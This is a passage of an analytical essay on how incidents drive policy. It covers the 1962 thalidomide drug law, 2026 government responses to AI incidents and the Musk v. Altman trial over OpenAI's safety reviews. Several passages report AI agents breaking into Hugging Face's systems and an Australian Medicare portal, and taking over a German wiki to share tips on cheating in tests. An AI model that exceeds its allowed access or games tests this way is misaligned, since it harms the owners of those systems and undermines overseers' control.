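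People also disagree about what an event means. *Crisis Exploitation* (Boin, 't Hart and McConnell, 2009) calls this a framing contest. Some people play the event down as bad luck. Others admit it is serious but defend the existing policy, while critics present it as proof that the policy has failed. The outcome can decide what becomes law and who stays in office. After bombs killed nearly 200 people on trains in Madrid in March 2004, Spain's government blamed Basque separatists. Evidence soon pointed to Islamist militants, and the government lost an election three days after the attack.

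Drawing on fifteen cases, Boin, 't Hart and McConnell suggested that the result depends on factors such as whether the cause lay inside the government, how long its leaders had held office and who ran the official inquiry. Fifteen cases are too few to test these factors properly, since even four yes-or-no factors can combine in sixteen ways. In *From Crisis to Reform* (2022), Boin and 't Hart warn reformers not to be too optimistic, because many crises lead to no reform.

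The statistical evidence about scandals is better. In *Scandal Potential*, Nyhan (2015) used weekly data from 1977 to 2008 to study when the *Washington Post* began to describe a controversy about a US president's administration as a scandal. He argued that a scandal needs an opposition party to push the allegation and reporters to cover it, and that both have more reason to do so when the opposition's voters dislike the president and when there is little other news.

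The data supported both predictions. In one week of autumn 2003, the Justice Department was investigating who had leaked the name of Valerie Plame, a CIA officer, and only 16% of Democrats approved of George W. Bush. In Nyhan's model, the chance that a scandal would start that week was 52%. If Bush had still had the 80% approval among Democrats that he reached after the September 11 attacks, the chance would have been 11%.

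The effect of other news on scandals is harder to measure, because a scandal is news and makes any week look busy. Nyhan therefore used events that no president could have arranged, such as hurricanes, plane crashes and mass shootings. No scandal began in a week with one of these events. Scandals are rare, so few would be expected in those weeks anyway, but the estimated effect was statistically significant. *Media Scandals Are Political Events* (Nyhan, 2021) found a similar pattern among state governors, using disasters in neighbouring states as the competing news. Unpopular governors had more scandals, while opposition control of the legislature or the attorney general's office made no detectable difference.

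These studies are about politicians, and the first covers only five presidents. If their findings also apply to companies, an incident at an unpopular company in a slow news week should cause far more trouble than an identical one at a popular company in the week of a hurricane.

### The drug law that thalidomide rescued

The American drug law of 1962 is the classic case of an incident saving a bill. Senator Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat who chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, began hearings on the drug industry in 1959. He was mainly interested in prices. *The price of pills* (Wilkening, 2019) gives the example of a diabetes pill that cost Upjohn one cent to make and patients 14 cents to buy. Upjohn's president testified that the company had based the price on competing treatments, including insulin.

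The question of whether drugs worked came up almost by accident, when a former drug company executive who was criticising the industry's advertisements added that some of the products were useless. FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, an interview with the agency's historian John Swann, describes how much attention the remark attracted. The law at the time, which dated from 1938, required companies to show that a new drug was safe but did not explicitly require them to show that it worked.

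After 17 months of hearings, Kefauver introduced a bill in 1961 that covered both subjects. To lower prices, it would have made companies license new drugs to competitors after three years for a fee of 8%. It would also have stopped them from extending their protection with slightly altered drugs that worked no better than the originals. Separately, companies would have had to prove their drugs were effective, and the FDA would have policed their advertising.

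The industry's portrayal of the bill prevailed at first. It advertised in magazines such as *Reader's Digest* and presented the bill as a communist attack on free enterprise. Parke-Davis, a Detroit drug maker, encouraged its employees and shareholders to write to the Senate, and one Michigan senator reportedly received many nearly identical letters. The American Medical Association, which earned much of its income from drug advertisements in its journal, argued that only practising doctors could judge whether a drug worked. Kefauver refused to cut anything from the bill, the Kennedy administration withheld its support, and the bill stalled.

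Meanwhile Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer at the FDA, was refusing to approve a sedative called thalidomide. It was already on sale in other countries, where doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. The American application arrived in September 1960, and Kelsey thought its evidence was closer to testimonials than to clinical research. She kept asking for more, even after the company complained to her superior. In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to babies born with missing or stunted limbs. Swann puts the number of birth defects worldwide at 8,000 to 10,000.

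The news reached Washington months before it had much effect there. In April 1962 Helen Taussig, a children's heart specialist who had seen affected babies in Europe, told FDA officials what she had found, and she later told Congress. The *New York Times* and the Associated Press ran a couple of reports, but coverage soon faded. In July Kefauver and his staff leaked the account of Kelsey's resistance to the *Washington Post*, which put it on the front page, and reporters around the world then covered the story.

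Doctors had known about the birth defects since the previous year. The leak added an American heroine and a company that had pressed her to give in, which turned a foreign disaster into a story about American drug law. The harm alone had not caused a scandal, which supports the idea that politicians and reporters have to turn an event into one together.

In August President Kennedy warned Americans that they might still have thalidomide in their medicine cabinets. The company had given the drug to more than 1,000 doctors for what it called an investigation, and the doctors had passed it on to as many as 20,000 patients, including more than 600 pregnant women. About 17 births in the United States were affected, roughly ten of them because of this distribution. Congress passed a revised version of Kefauver's bill without opposition, and Kennedy signed it in October, less than three months after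 the leak.

The scare made the bill urgent and won it votes, but Kefauver had already prepared the case for requiring proof of effectiveness. To get his law, he gave up most of what he had started the inquiry to achieve. Congress dropped the changes to patent law, and *Orphans in the Market* reports that the final version lacked most of the provisions meant to increase price competition.

The law's best-known requirement, proof that a drug works, had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. Glauberman (1997) points out in *The Real Thalidomide Baby* that the old law already covered unsafe drugs, at least in theory, and that Kelsey had used it to keep thalidomide off the market. Other parts of the new law did address the incident. Companies now needed patients' consent to test drugs on them, and the FDA gained more control over the tests. Under the old rules, an application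 took effect after 60 days unless the FDA acted, and the agency could postpone it for no more than 180 days. Congress extended the 60-day deadline to 90 days and abolished the 180-day limit.

Critics still argue that Congress used the thalidomide tragedy to pass a harmful law. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the country got about 25 fewer new drugs a year because of the law. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes Charles Hooper and David Henderson, who think that the lack of those drugs killed more people than thalidomide did. Whether they are right depends on how good the drugs would have been, which a simple count doesn't measure. The law also led the FDA to remove most fixed combinations of antibiotics from the market. It made controlled trials routine, and only such a trial settled whether Vioxx was dangerous.

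The 1938 law had a similar history, but it more directly addressed the incident that prompted it. In 1937 a company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a chemical relative of antifreeze, checked the mixture for taste and colour, and sold it. More than 100 people died, and even basic safety tests would have prevented those deaths. Congress then gave serious attention to reform bills that had been making little progress, and the resulting law required proof of safety before sale.

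### Demands on AI companies in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two Democratic members of the House of Representatives, Pat Ryan of New York and Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to ask OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. According to Ryan, OpenAI refused to answer. In September Reuters revealed that other OpenAI agents had earlier taken over a German wiki and used it to share tips on cheating in tests. In *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki*, Nolan (2026) reports that Ryan promised hearings if Democrats won the House in November.

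If Nyhan's results for governors apply here, Democratic control of the House would not by itself make a scandal more likely, but it would let Democratic committee chairs issue subpoenas, which are much harder to ignore than letters. The new Congress does not meet until January 2027, so the promise was still untested in early December.

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, used the wiki incident to argue for mandatory reporting. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and the European Commission had confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI. Bores asked whether OpenAI had deliberately stonewalled Congress while answering the Europeans. The contrast is a good argument for a legal duty to report, but the accusation is harder to support because the Commission would not say when the report arrived. If OpenAI sent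 it only after Reuters published its story, it had until then kept the incident from officials in both the US and Europe.

OpenAI described the wiki case as misalignment similar to cases it had already disclosed. It said the industry had no standard for reporting such cases and promised to publish a framework within weeks. This could be a sincere attempt to fill a gap, but it would also suit a company that wanted concern to fade before legislators acted. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Nolan that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and called for broader laws. He said the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover these events.

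Demands for mandatory reporting were older than the incidents. New York's law on frontier AI, the RAISE Act, which Bores had sponsored, and a similar law in California both date from 2025. The agents exposed a gap in these laws when they were about a year old or less. The demand fits this incident well, because a duty to report could have given Ryan and Casar their answer and let other companies start looking for the same behaviour sooner, though it would not have kept the agents off the wiki.

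State attorneys general have sued OpenAI under existing laws. Florida's attorney general did so in June 2026, and eight others followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Their complaints include chats that encouraged delusions or gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

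These suits have little to do with runaway agents. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general had already jointly warned AI companies about harm to children. But by October 2026, OpenAI had spent three months explaining what its agents had done. If companies are like presidents in this respect, that would make reporters and politicians more willing to pursue any other complaint against it.

Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders made the most sweeping demand in September, when they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, had already organised an open letter for a six-month pause in 2023 and a call to prohibit superintelligence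 in 2025.

The incidents support only part of the argument for a ban. Agents that cheat in tests and break into other people's systems are good evidence that developers can't fully control the models they have now. A supporter of the ban also has to show that developers will not gain that control as models improve, which is a forecast. The bill had not become law by early December. Casar may have begun to scale back his proposal, as Kefauver eventually had to. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reported that in November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

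Public attention to AI risk also surged in September after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). A resignation harms nobody, so it does not meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event. Kingdon's looser definition included symbols that capture what people already vaguely suspect, and an insider who quits over safety is a good example. Giving up a job at a leading company is decent evidence of sincerity but weaker evidence that AI could cause extinction, because sincere people inside the same companies disagree about the size of the risk.

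Congress acted on thalidomide less than three months after the story reached the front page, but Kefauver had already spent two and a half years on hearings and drafting. The AI bills of 2026 had no such preparation. Birkland looked for an event's effects over the following two years, and by that measure it is far too early to conclude that the AI incidents had no effect.

### The order to Anthropic

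The executive branch had acted earlier, before the public knew about any of OpenAI's runaway agents. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. The government's first response was hesitant. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that President Trump delayed an executive order on voluntary reporting because he did not want to threaten America's lead over China. He then issued a weaker order on 2 June. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, quotes the order's assurance that it did not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

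A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, which was essentially Mythos with safeguards for public use. The law firm briefing *License to model* (HSF Kramer, 2026) says the government then cited reports that people could override those safeguards and use the model to create cybersecurity threats. The government was responding to a hazard finding about what Fable could do, not to an attack that someone had carried out with it.

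On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5 unless it first obtained US approval, and gave the company 90 minutes to comply. The ban covered foreign employees of American companies and security specialists in allied countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic suspended both models for everyone a day later. Few companies can check the citizenship of every chatbot user, so the order was likely to cut off the general public as well.

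The Commerce Department relied on export controls, which it normally uses for things like advanced chips. Under these rules, an American company that shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in the United States has in effect exported it to the engineer's country. The department applied the same principle to people who merely used a model. According to Lawfare, this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

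The Harvard Law Review explains why the fit was poor. A model's future answers do not exist yet, and Commerce's own export bureau has said that potential access to something does not count as releasing it. The department could in principle have added the models themselves to its list of controlled items, but the category that would have covered them came from a Biden administration rule that Trump's officials had rescinded in May 2025.

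The government lifted its restrictions in two steps. On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* quotes his finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for these organisations. The permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the remaining restrictions on both models, and Anthropic restored access to them the next day.

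The government's worry was reasonable, since Anthropic had announced how well Mythos could hack. But a ban based on nationality is a poor remedy for weak safeguards, because an American criminal can override them as easily as a foreign one. The ban also kept out foreign defenders who could have used Mythos to find security flaws in their software. A better order would have specified the weakness and the test a repaired model had to pass.

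The order may also have made American AI harder to sell abroad. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), a technology industry source warned that foreign customers would hesitate to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could switch it off. The source had a commercial interest in saying so, but customers had just seen Washington do this.

Just Security notes that it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic, and that some people suspected a link to an earlier dispute. The Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk in February, and the two were in a legal battle over Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for purposes such as fully automated killing and mass domestic surveillance.

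The suspicion is reasonable but unproven. Mythos's hacking ability was a legitimate reason to look at Anthropic first. The government also put some pressure on OpenAI, which initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at its request, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026). Still, a request before a launch is much easier on a company than a public order to withdraw a product within 90 minutes.

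The Lawfare article argues that these steps amount to licensing in practice. No law makes a company ask permission to release a model, but a company that releases one against the government's wishes now knows it could lose the model. An ordinary licensing system would at least have published criteria, whereas in early November the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

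### The White House accord and the Medicare breach

By September the administration had actual incidents to respond to, but it asked for less than it had in June. Late that month OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of four commitments by AI companies, including one to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", which means they are not legally enforceable. The administration and the companies could cite the accord when legislators called for compulsory rules.

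*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026), an opinion article, argues that OpenAI quickly showed the weakness of this arrangement. Two days after Brockman signed, the company dismissed three safety researchers. One had been a point of contact for independent evaluators of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, which they deny.

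People who help AI whistleblowers wrote the article, so they have a side in the dispute, and outsiders cannot easily tell who is right about the dismissals. But their argument about enforcement holds either way. An auditor needs information that the company might prefer not to share, and if the company withholds it, that violates the accord but is not illegal.

In June an OpenAI agent breached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". By November the government was planning tougher rules, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

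Planning a crackdown can make sense even though the breach had minor effects, because nobody could be sure they were minor until someone looked. For about three months, Australian officials could not check for themselves what the agent had reached. An Australian politician risks little by being severe with a foreign company that got into a health system, but the prime minister volunteered that the harm was small, which people who want to make use of an incident rarely do. The breach most directly supports a duty to tell victims promptly. Broad limits on what AI agents may do would need further evidence.

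### Writing rules after an accident

The best argument for using incidents in politics is that they reveal what the existing rules missed. Before the thalidomide scare, the FDA thought the drug was in an ordinary trial involving a few dozen doctors. It then discovered that more than 1,000 were involved. Legislators are unlikely to find such a gap by reading the law, and the company that benefits from it has little reason to tell them.

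Incidents can also offset an imbalance in lobbying. Kefauver's bill would have saved each patient a modest amount of money and cost a few companies a great deal, so it was mostly the companies that organised. For a few months after July 1962, voters' concern outweighed the letters from Detroit.

However, the last accident may be a poor guide to the next. Suppose there are 20 equally likely ways for an AI agent to cause serious harm. A law that completely prevents the one that just happened removes only 5% of the risk, yet legislators may feel that they have dealt with the problem. A general duty to test products or report failures can also help with the other 19. This makes the mismatch between thalidomide and the law that followed less of a weakness. Requiring proof of effectiveness would not have stopped thalidomide, but the trials that companies ran to provide that proof later uncovered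 dangers that nobody had in mind in 1962.

The other danger is that officials use power selectively, which is easier with an order than with a bill. Kefauver exploited an incident very deliberately, but he still had to write rules that applied to every drug company, defend them in public and win a vote, and he lost his price controls in the process. Lutnick could act against one company in an afternoon with an order. An emergency may sometimes require that speed. If the government had to publish its evidence soon afterwards and say what the company must do to end the restriction, outsiders could judge whether it would have treated a friendlier company the same way.

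## Safety incidents in fights for control of OpenAI

An accuser can also use an incident to argue that someone else should run the company. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and one of them later testified that his handling of two safety reviews was among the reasons. He returned within days. In spring 2026 Elon Musk's lawyers raised the same reviews before a jury, in a lawsuit that sought to remove Altman again. There is no evidence that his handling of either review hurt anyone.

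### The two reviews

Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and could build OpenAI's models into its own products. The two companies ran a joint Deployment Safety Board, separate from OpenAI's board of directors, to review powerful models before release. Microsoft says the safety board's procedures date to 2021 and that the safety board reviewed GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

But in 2022, before that review, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Indian users of its search engine, Bing. Bing's chatbot became notorious in February 2023 for telling a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him, and Fortune (2023) reported that Indian users seemed to have had a preview of it months earlier. Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 "based on earlier models". That may have been accurate for 2020, but it didn't mention GPT-4. In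 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the GPT-4 test to the *New York Times*. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* says that Microsoft first denied the test and later confirmed it.

Madhyamam, summarising a *New Yorker* investigation, also reports that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance. If so, Microsoft broke the rule, and the complaint against Altman is only that he didn't tell OpenAI's directors. Windows Central reports that he attended a board meeting without mentioning the test.

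The other episode concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced less than two weeks before Altman's dismissal. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go to the safety board. The *New Yorker* identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and his account did not match Altman's. To be safe, she made sure the safety board reviewed the model. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had told her the truth, she answered "No", as Peters reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*.

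The India test is the better established of the two, since Microsoft confirmed it. The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo rests mostly on Murati's memory of what Altman and Kwon told her, and by her account the model did get its review. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, testified that they had seen screenshots of his claim about the legal department. Screenshots can show what Altman wrote, but not whether he was lying or had misunderstood a lawyer. Altman rejected the attacks on his honesty when he testified, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*.

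### A board that depended on its chief executive

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. In 2023 the nonprofit's directors still controlled the subsidiary. Their duty was to OpenAI's mission of making sure that highly capable AI benefits everyone. They could dismiss the chief executive without asking any investor, including Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion but had no vote.

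By that autumn the board had six members. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three were McCauley, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Most of what these three knew about OpenAI's products came from its executives. Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field's live coverage, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

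The directors were also fighting over seats. On such a small board, one or two changes could decide who had a majority. Toner's testimony, excerpted in Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, describes a deadlock over adding an AI safety expert. She said Altman stalled and generally proposed people with commercial backgrounds instead. In April 2023 he had suggested that D'Angelo leave because of a conflict of interest. Toner thought Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had begun to supervise them more closely.

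### The dismissal and return

Bloomberg Government reported that Sutskever had doubted Altman's leadership for about a year. Farrow and Marantz (2026) write in *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* that he sent secret memos to the three outside directors in autumn 2023. One 52-page memo accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Some of the supporting material came from Murati.

On 16 November Sutskever and the three outside directors signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive. In their public statement the next day, they said they had dismissed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They did not mention India, GPT-4 Turbo or any other example.

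The directors lost control of events over the weekend. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and everyone who wanted to follow him. More than 750 employees, nearly the whole company, signed a letter threatening to accept. Murati's signature came first, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. Sutskever signed too, and later testified that he had thought "OpenAI would be destroyed" without Altman. The directors replaced Murati with an outsider, Emmett Shear, but within days they agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

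The directors had reasons they could have given, and Murati texted Altman that weekend that they had walked her through all of them. But much of their evidence came from her and Sutskever, and both were soon working for Altman's return. Toner testified that Murati showed no interest in telling her staff how much she had contributed to the decision. She also said that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati has a fair complaint that the directors' process was not transparent and nobody could trust it.

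Concern about safety even brought Altman some support. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, signed the employees' letter because she feared that her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care less about safety. The directors never gave staff like her a specific safety reason to weigh against that fear.

### Was it about safety?

In a 2024 podcast, Toner said that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety procedures. At the trial, she testified that a pattern of behaviour, which included manipulating the board's decisions, led to the dismissal, rather than a single act.

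McCauley's deposition gives the most specific account. A lawyer read out six incidents, and she agreed that each had counted. Four of them concerned safety:

- the failure to add a safety expert to the board
- Altman's statement that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4
- his silence about the India test
- his claim that GPT-4 Turbo did not need a review

The other two were his failure to tell the directors before releasing ChatGPT and a claim, which McCauley called false, that she had said Toner should obviously leave the board. The lawyer chose the incidents and the wording, so the list can't show how much each incident mattered to her.

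Three of the four safety incidents are about whether Altman gave people accurate information about a review, and the fourth is about who would sit on the board. None of the complaints was that a model was dangerous. Murati described her own criticism as "completely management related", and this is supported by a document she wrote to Altman in September 2022, more than a year before his dismissal, about constant panic, shifting priorities and pressure to do everything fast.

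After Altman's return, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate his dismissal. In March 2024 the company announced that the firm had concluded the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety. The firm also concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Shivon Zilis, who had left the board earlier in 2023, testified that she was very concerned that the public had not heard what really happened. She has four children with Musk and is hardly neutral, but OpenAI did publish only a summary of the investigation, not the full report.

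The claim that the directors dismissed Altman over safety is therefore too simple. If they had thought GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous, the obvious step would have been to stop its release, but nothing in their accounts suggests that they tried.

The claim that safety was a pretext fits the facts even less well. If it had been, the directors would probably have cited safety in public when they most needed support, but they did not. Shear wrote during the crisis that they had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. McCauley's testimony about the screenshots suggests that she and Toner already had this evidence in 2023, which weakens the objection that they stressed safety only later, when they had an unpopular decision to defend.

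At OpenAI, safety was hard to separate from trust in the chief executive, Altman. An outside director could not test GPT-4 herself, so she depended on his word that the safety board had approved a model. If he was wrong about one model, even a harmless one, she could not rely on what he told her about the next. The directors may also have had a personal reason to look for faults, since according to Toner and McCauley, Altman had worked against two of the four who voted to dismiss him.

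### The incidents in Musk's lawsuit

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. He sued in 2024, the year after he founded xAI, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit. He wanted about $150 billion paid to OpenAI's nonprofit, the company's for-profit conversion reversed, and both men removed. In its counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) said Musk had quit in 2018 because the other founders refused to give him control or let Tesla absorb the company.

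The trial began in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Two days earlier, Musk and Brockman had exchanged texts about a settlement. When the talks failed, Musk wrote that by the end of the week Brockman and Altman would be "the most hated men in America", as Wang (2026) reported in *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, did not let the jury see those texts. The texts suggest Musk wanted the trial to damage his opponents' reputations whether or not he won.

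In 2023, the directors had considered the two safety reviews when asking whether they could rely on Altman. Musk's lawyers needed the reviews to help show that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, which included safety. They also wanted jurors to distrust Altman, because much of the case depended on whose memory of old promises the jury believed. The testimony of Toner, McCauley and Murati was useful for both purposes.

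One of Musk's lawyers, Steven Molo, asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, about the release of GPT-4 Turbo. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Molo contended Altman had released the model without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, but his answer assumed that Molo's account was true. The day before, the jury had seen video testimony in which Murati said she had made sure the model she was discussing was reviewed. If that model was GPT-4 Turbo, Molo had presented a disputed attempt to avoid a review as a release without one.

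Schizer said he charged $1,500 an hour and had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 so far. The fee is a reason for some caution, but the bigger problem is that his view assumes Altman knowingly misled people. His view is reasonable if that is true, but it isn't evidence that it is.

Campbell testified on the same day and raised the India test. She said the model had not presented a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed to set "strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. This is the best argument for taking the episode seriously, because a company that skips reviews when the risk looks low is relying on its own guess, which the review is meant to check. But if Microsoft ignored OpenAI's advice, the episode is better evidence of OpenAI's weak control over its partner than of carelessness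 at OpenAI.

Campbell also said that OpenAI had become more focused on products. In 2024 it dissolved her team, which studied how to prepare for highly capable AI, and another team that worked on keeping such systems under human control. She left because she saw no suitable work elsewhere in the company. Her account is more relevant to Musk's claim than one unreviewed test is, because it concerns what OpenAI chose to fund over several years.

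OpenAI's lawyers then got Campbell to say that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. She had no inside knowledge of xAI, so her opinion is weak evidence about the two companies. The testimony still hurt Musk with the jury because he had called her as a witness. It did not refute his claim, though, since a charity can break its promises even if a competitor behaves worse.

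### xAI's own record

Gonzalez Rogers tried to keep the case narrow. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she told the lawyers, and she barred discussion of whether AI might wipe out humanity. The jury had to decide whether OpenAI's leaders had broken their obligations to the charity, and frightening testimony about AI could have distracted jurors. With the jury out of the room, she also said that Musk was building a company "in the exact same space" despite the risks he described.

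Her ruling did not keep safety out of the trial entirely, because Musk had presented himself as a defender of safety. He then failed to keep out xAI's safety record, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026). William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, asked him whether running an AI company for profit created a safety risk, and Musk said it created some. Savitt asked whether xAI had that risk too, and Musk answered "Yes", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

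The Verge's *Mechahitler might be a bad look for the AI safety defender* reported that Savitt also asked Musk about the effects of racist or sexist training material, and brought up a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms that xAI was fighting. When Savitt mentioned OpenAI's "safety card", a document that sets out a model's risks and test results, Musk asked why it would be a card, although xAI publishes similar documents. The week was awkward for Musk because he had said in his deposition that people had killed themselves because of ChatGPT but nobody had because of Grok.

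xAI's record could not show whether OpenAI had betrayed its donors, but it was a fair way to test Musk's explanation of why he had sued. Savitt's theory was that the lawsuit was an attempt "to gin up something to harm a competitor". A man who objected to profit at OpenAI on safety grounds, and accepted the same risk at his own company, made that theory easier to believe. Musk's answer was that he objected to turning a nonprofit into a business, and not to AI companies making money as such. That is consistent, but it makes the safety argument much less important to his case.

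### A verdict about dates

On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The judge did not have to follow their advisory verdict, but she accepted it and dismissed his claims. Taha (2026), in *Jury throws out Musk case against OpenAI*, quotes her saying that a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because when the time limit had run out was a question of fact.

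Musk's complaint about OpenAI's structure was filed after the three-year limit had passed. The India test and the argument over GPT-4 Turbo both happened within three years of the lawsuit, but they were supporting evidence for that complaint, not what Musk was suing over. The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether Altman had lied to Murati.

Musk responded to the outcome by writing on X that the judge had granted a licence "to loot charities". Microsoft, which Musk had accused of helping OpenAI, said the facts had long been clear. Neither response provides new information about the safety reviews.

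The lawsuit did not obviously help xAI. According to *Musk's Failed OpenAI Lawsuit Underscores xAI's Struggles* (Ostrovsky, 2026), Musk seemed to concede under oath that xAI had partly trained its models on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Downloads of Grok had fallen 60% since January, though most of that period came before the trial and Grok had other problems.

Altman's opponents outside the courtroom benefited more from the testimony. Tech Brew reported that allegations discussed at the trial had prompted a House Oversight Committee inquiry, and that Republican attorneys general wanted the US financial regulator to review Altman's investments. Altman's lawyers complained of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations". Politicians had shifted their attention from the safety reviews to Altman's finances, and a conflict of interest is easier to explain to voters than a dispute over whether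 a model needed approval.

### Evidence chosen by the parties

The lawsuit made far more information public than OpenAI or Microsoft had volunteered. In January 2026 the court unsealed thousands of pages, including parts of the depositions of Altman, Murati, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley. The trial added emails, text messages and entries from Brockman's diary. OpenAI itself had released a summary of WilmerHale's investigation, and Microsoft had given two misleading answers about India.

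Musk could get this material because a court can compel witnesses to testify and companies to hand over documents. Getting it was expensive, and few people without a competitor's interest and Musk's money would have paid for it. Employees can reveal some of the same facts, as Kokotajlo did, but they risk their jobs, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 may make others more cautious.

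A trial record is a poor substitute for an independent investigation. Lawyers choose which documents to show and which parts of a deposition to play. They also write the questions, so six "yes" answers can look like the witness's own account even though a lawyer composed it. Musk's side had a strong incentive to present the India test as a failure by Altman. The detail that OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the test comes from the *New Yorker*'s reporting.

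Many of the witnesses had interests of their own. Toner and McCauley had lost their seats on the board. Murati now runs a competing AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) notes that Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who had also compiled memos about Altman, left to found AI companies. These interests make documents from before the departures especially valuable. Murati wrote her 2022 complaints before her company existed and before Musk filed his lawsuit, so she could not have written them to help the company or influence the case.

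The safety board's dated records would be even better evidence. They could show when the board reviewed GPT-4 Turbo and whether anyone had tried to avoid the review, which is more than either side needed. Musk's lawyers had a simpler story if no review had taken place. OpenAI could have used the records to correct the lawyers, but that would have drawn attention to why Murati thought she had to insist on a review.

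## When a safety warning is called a sales pitch

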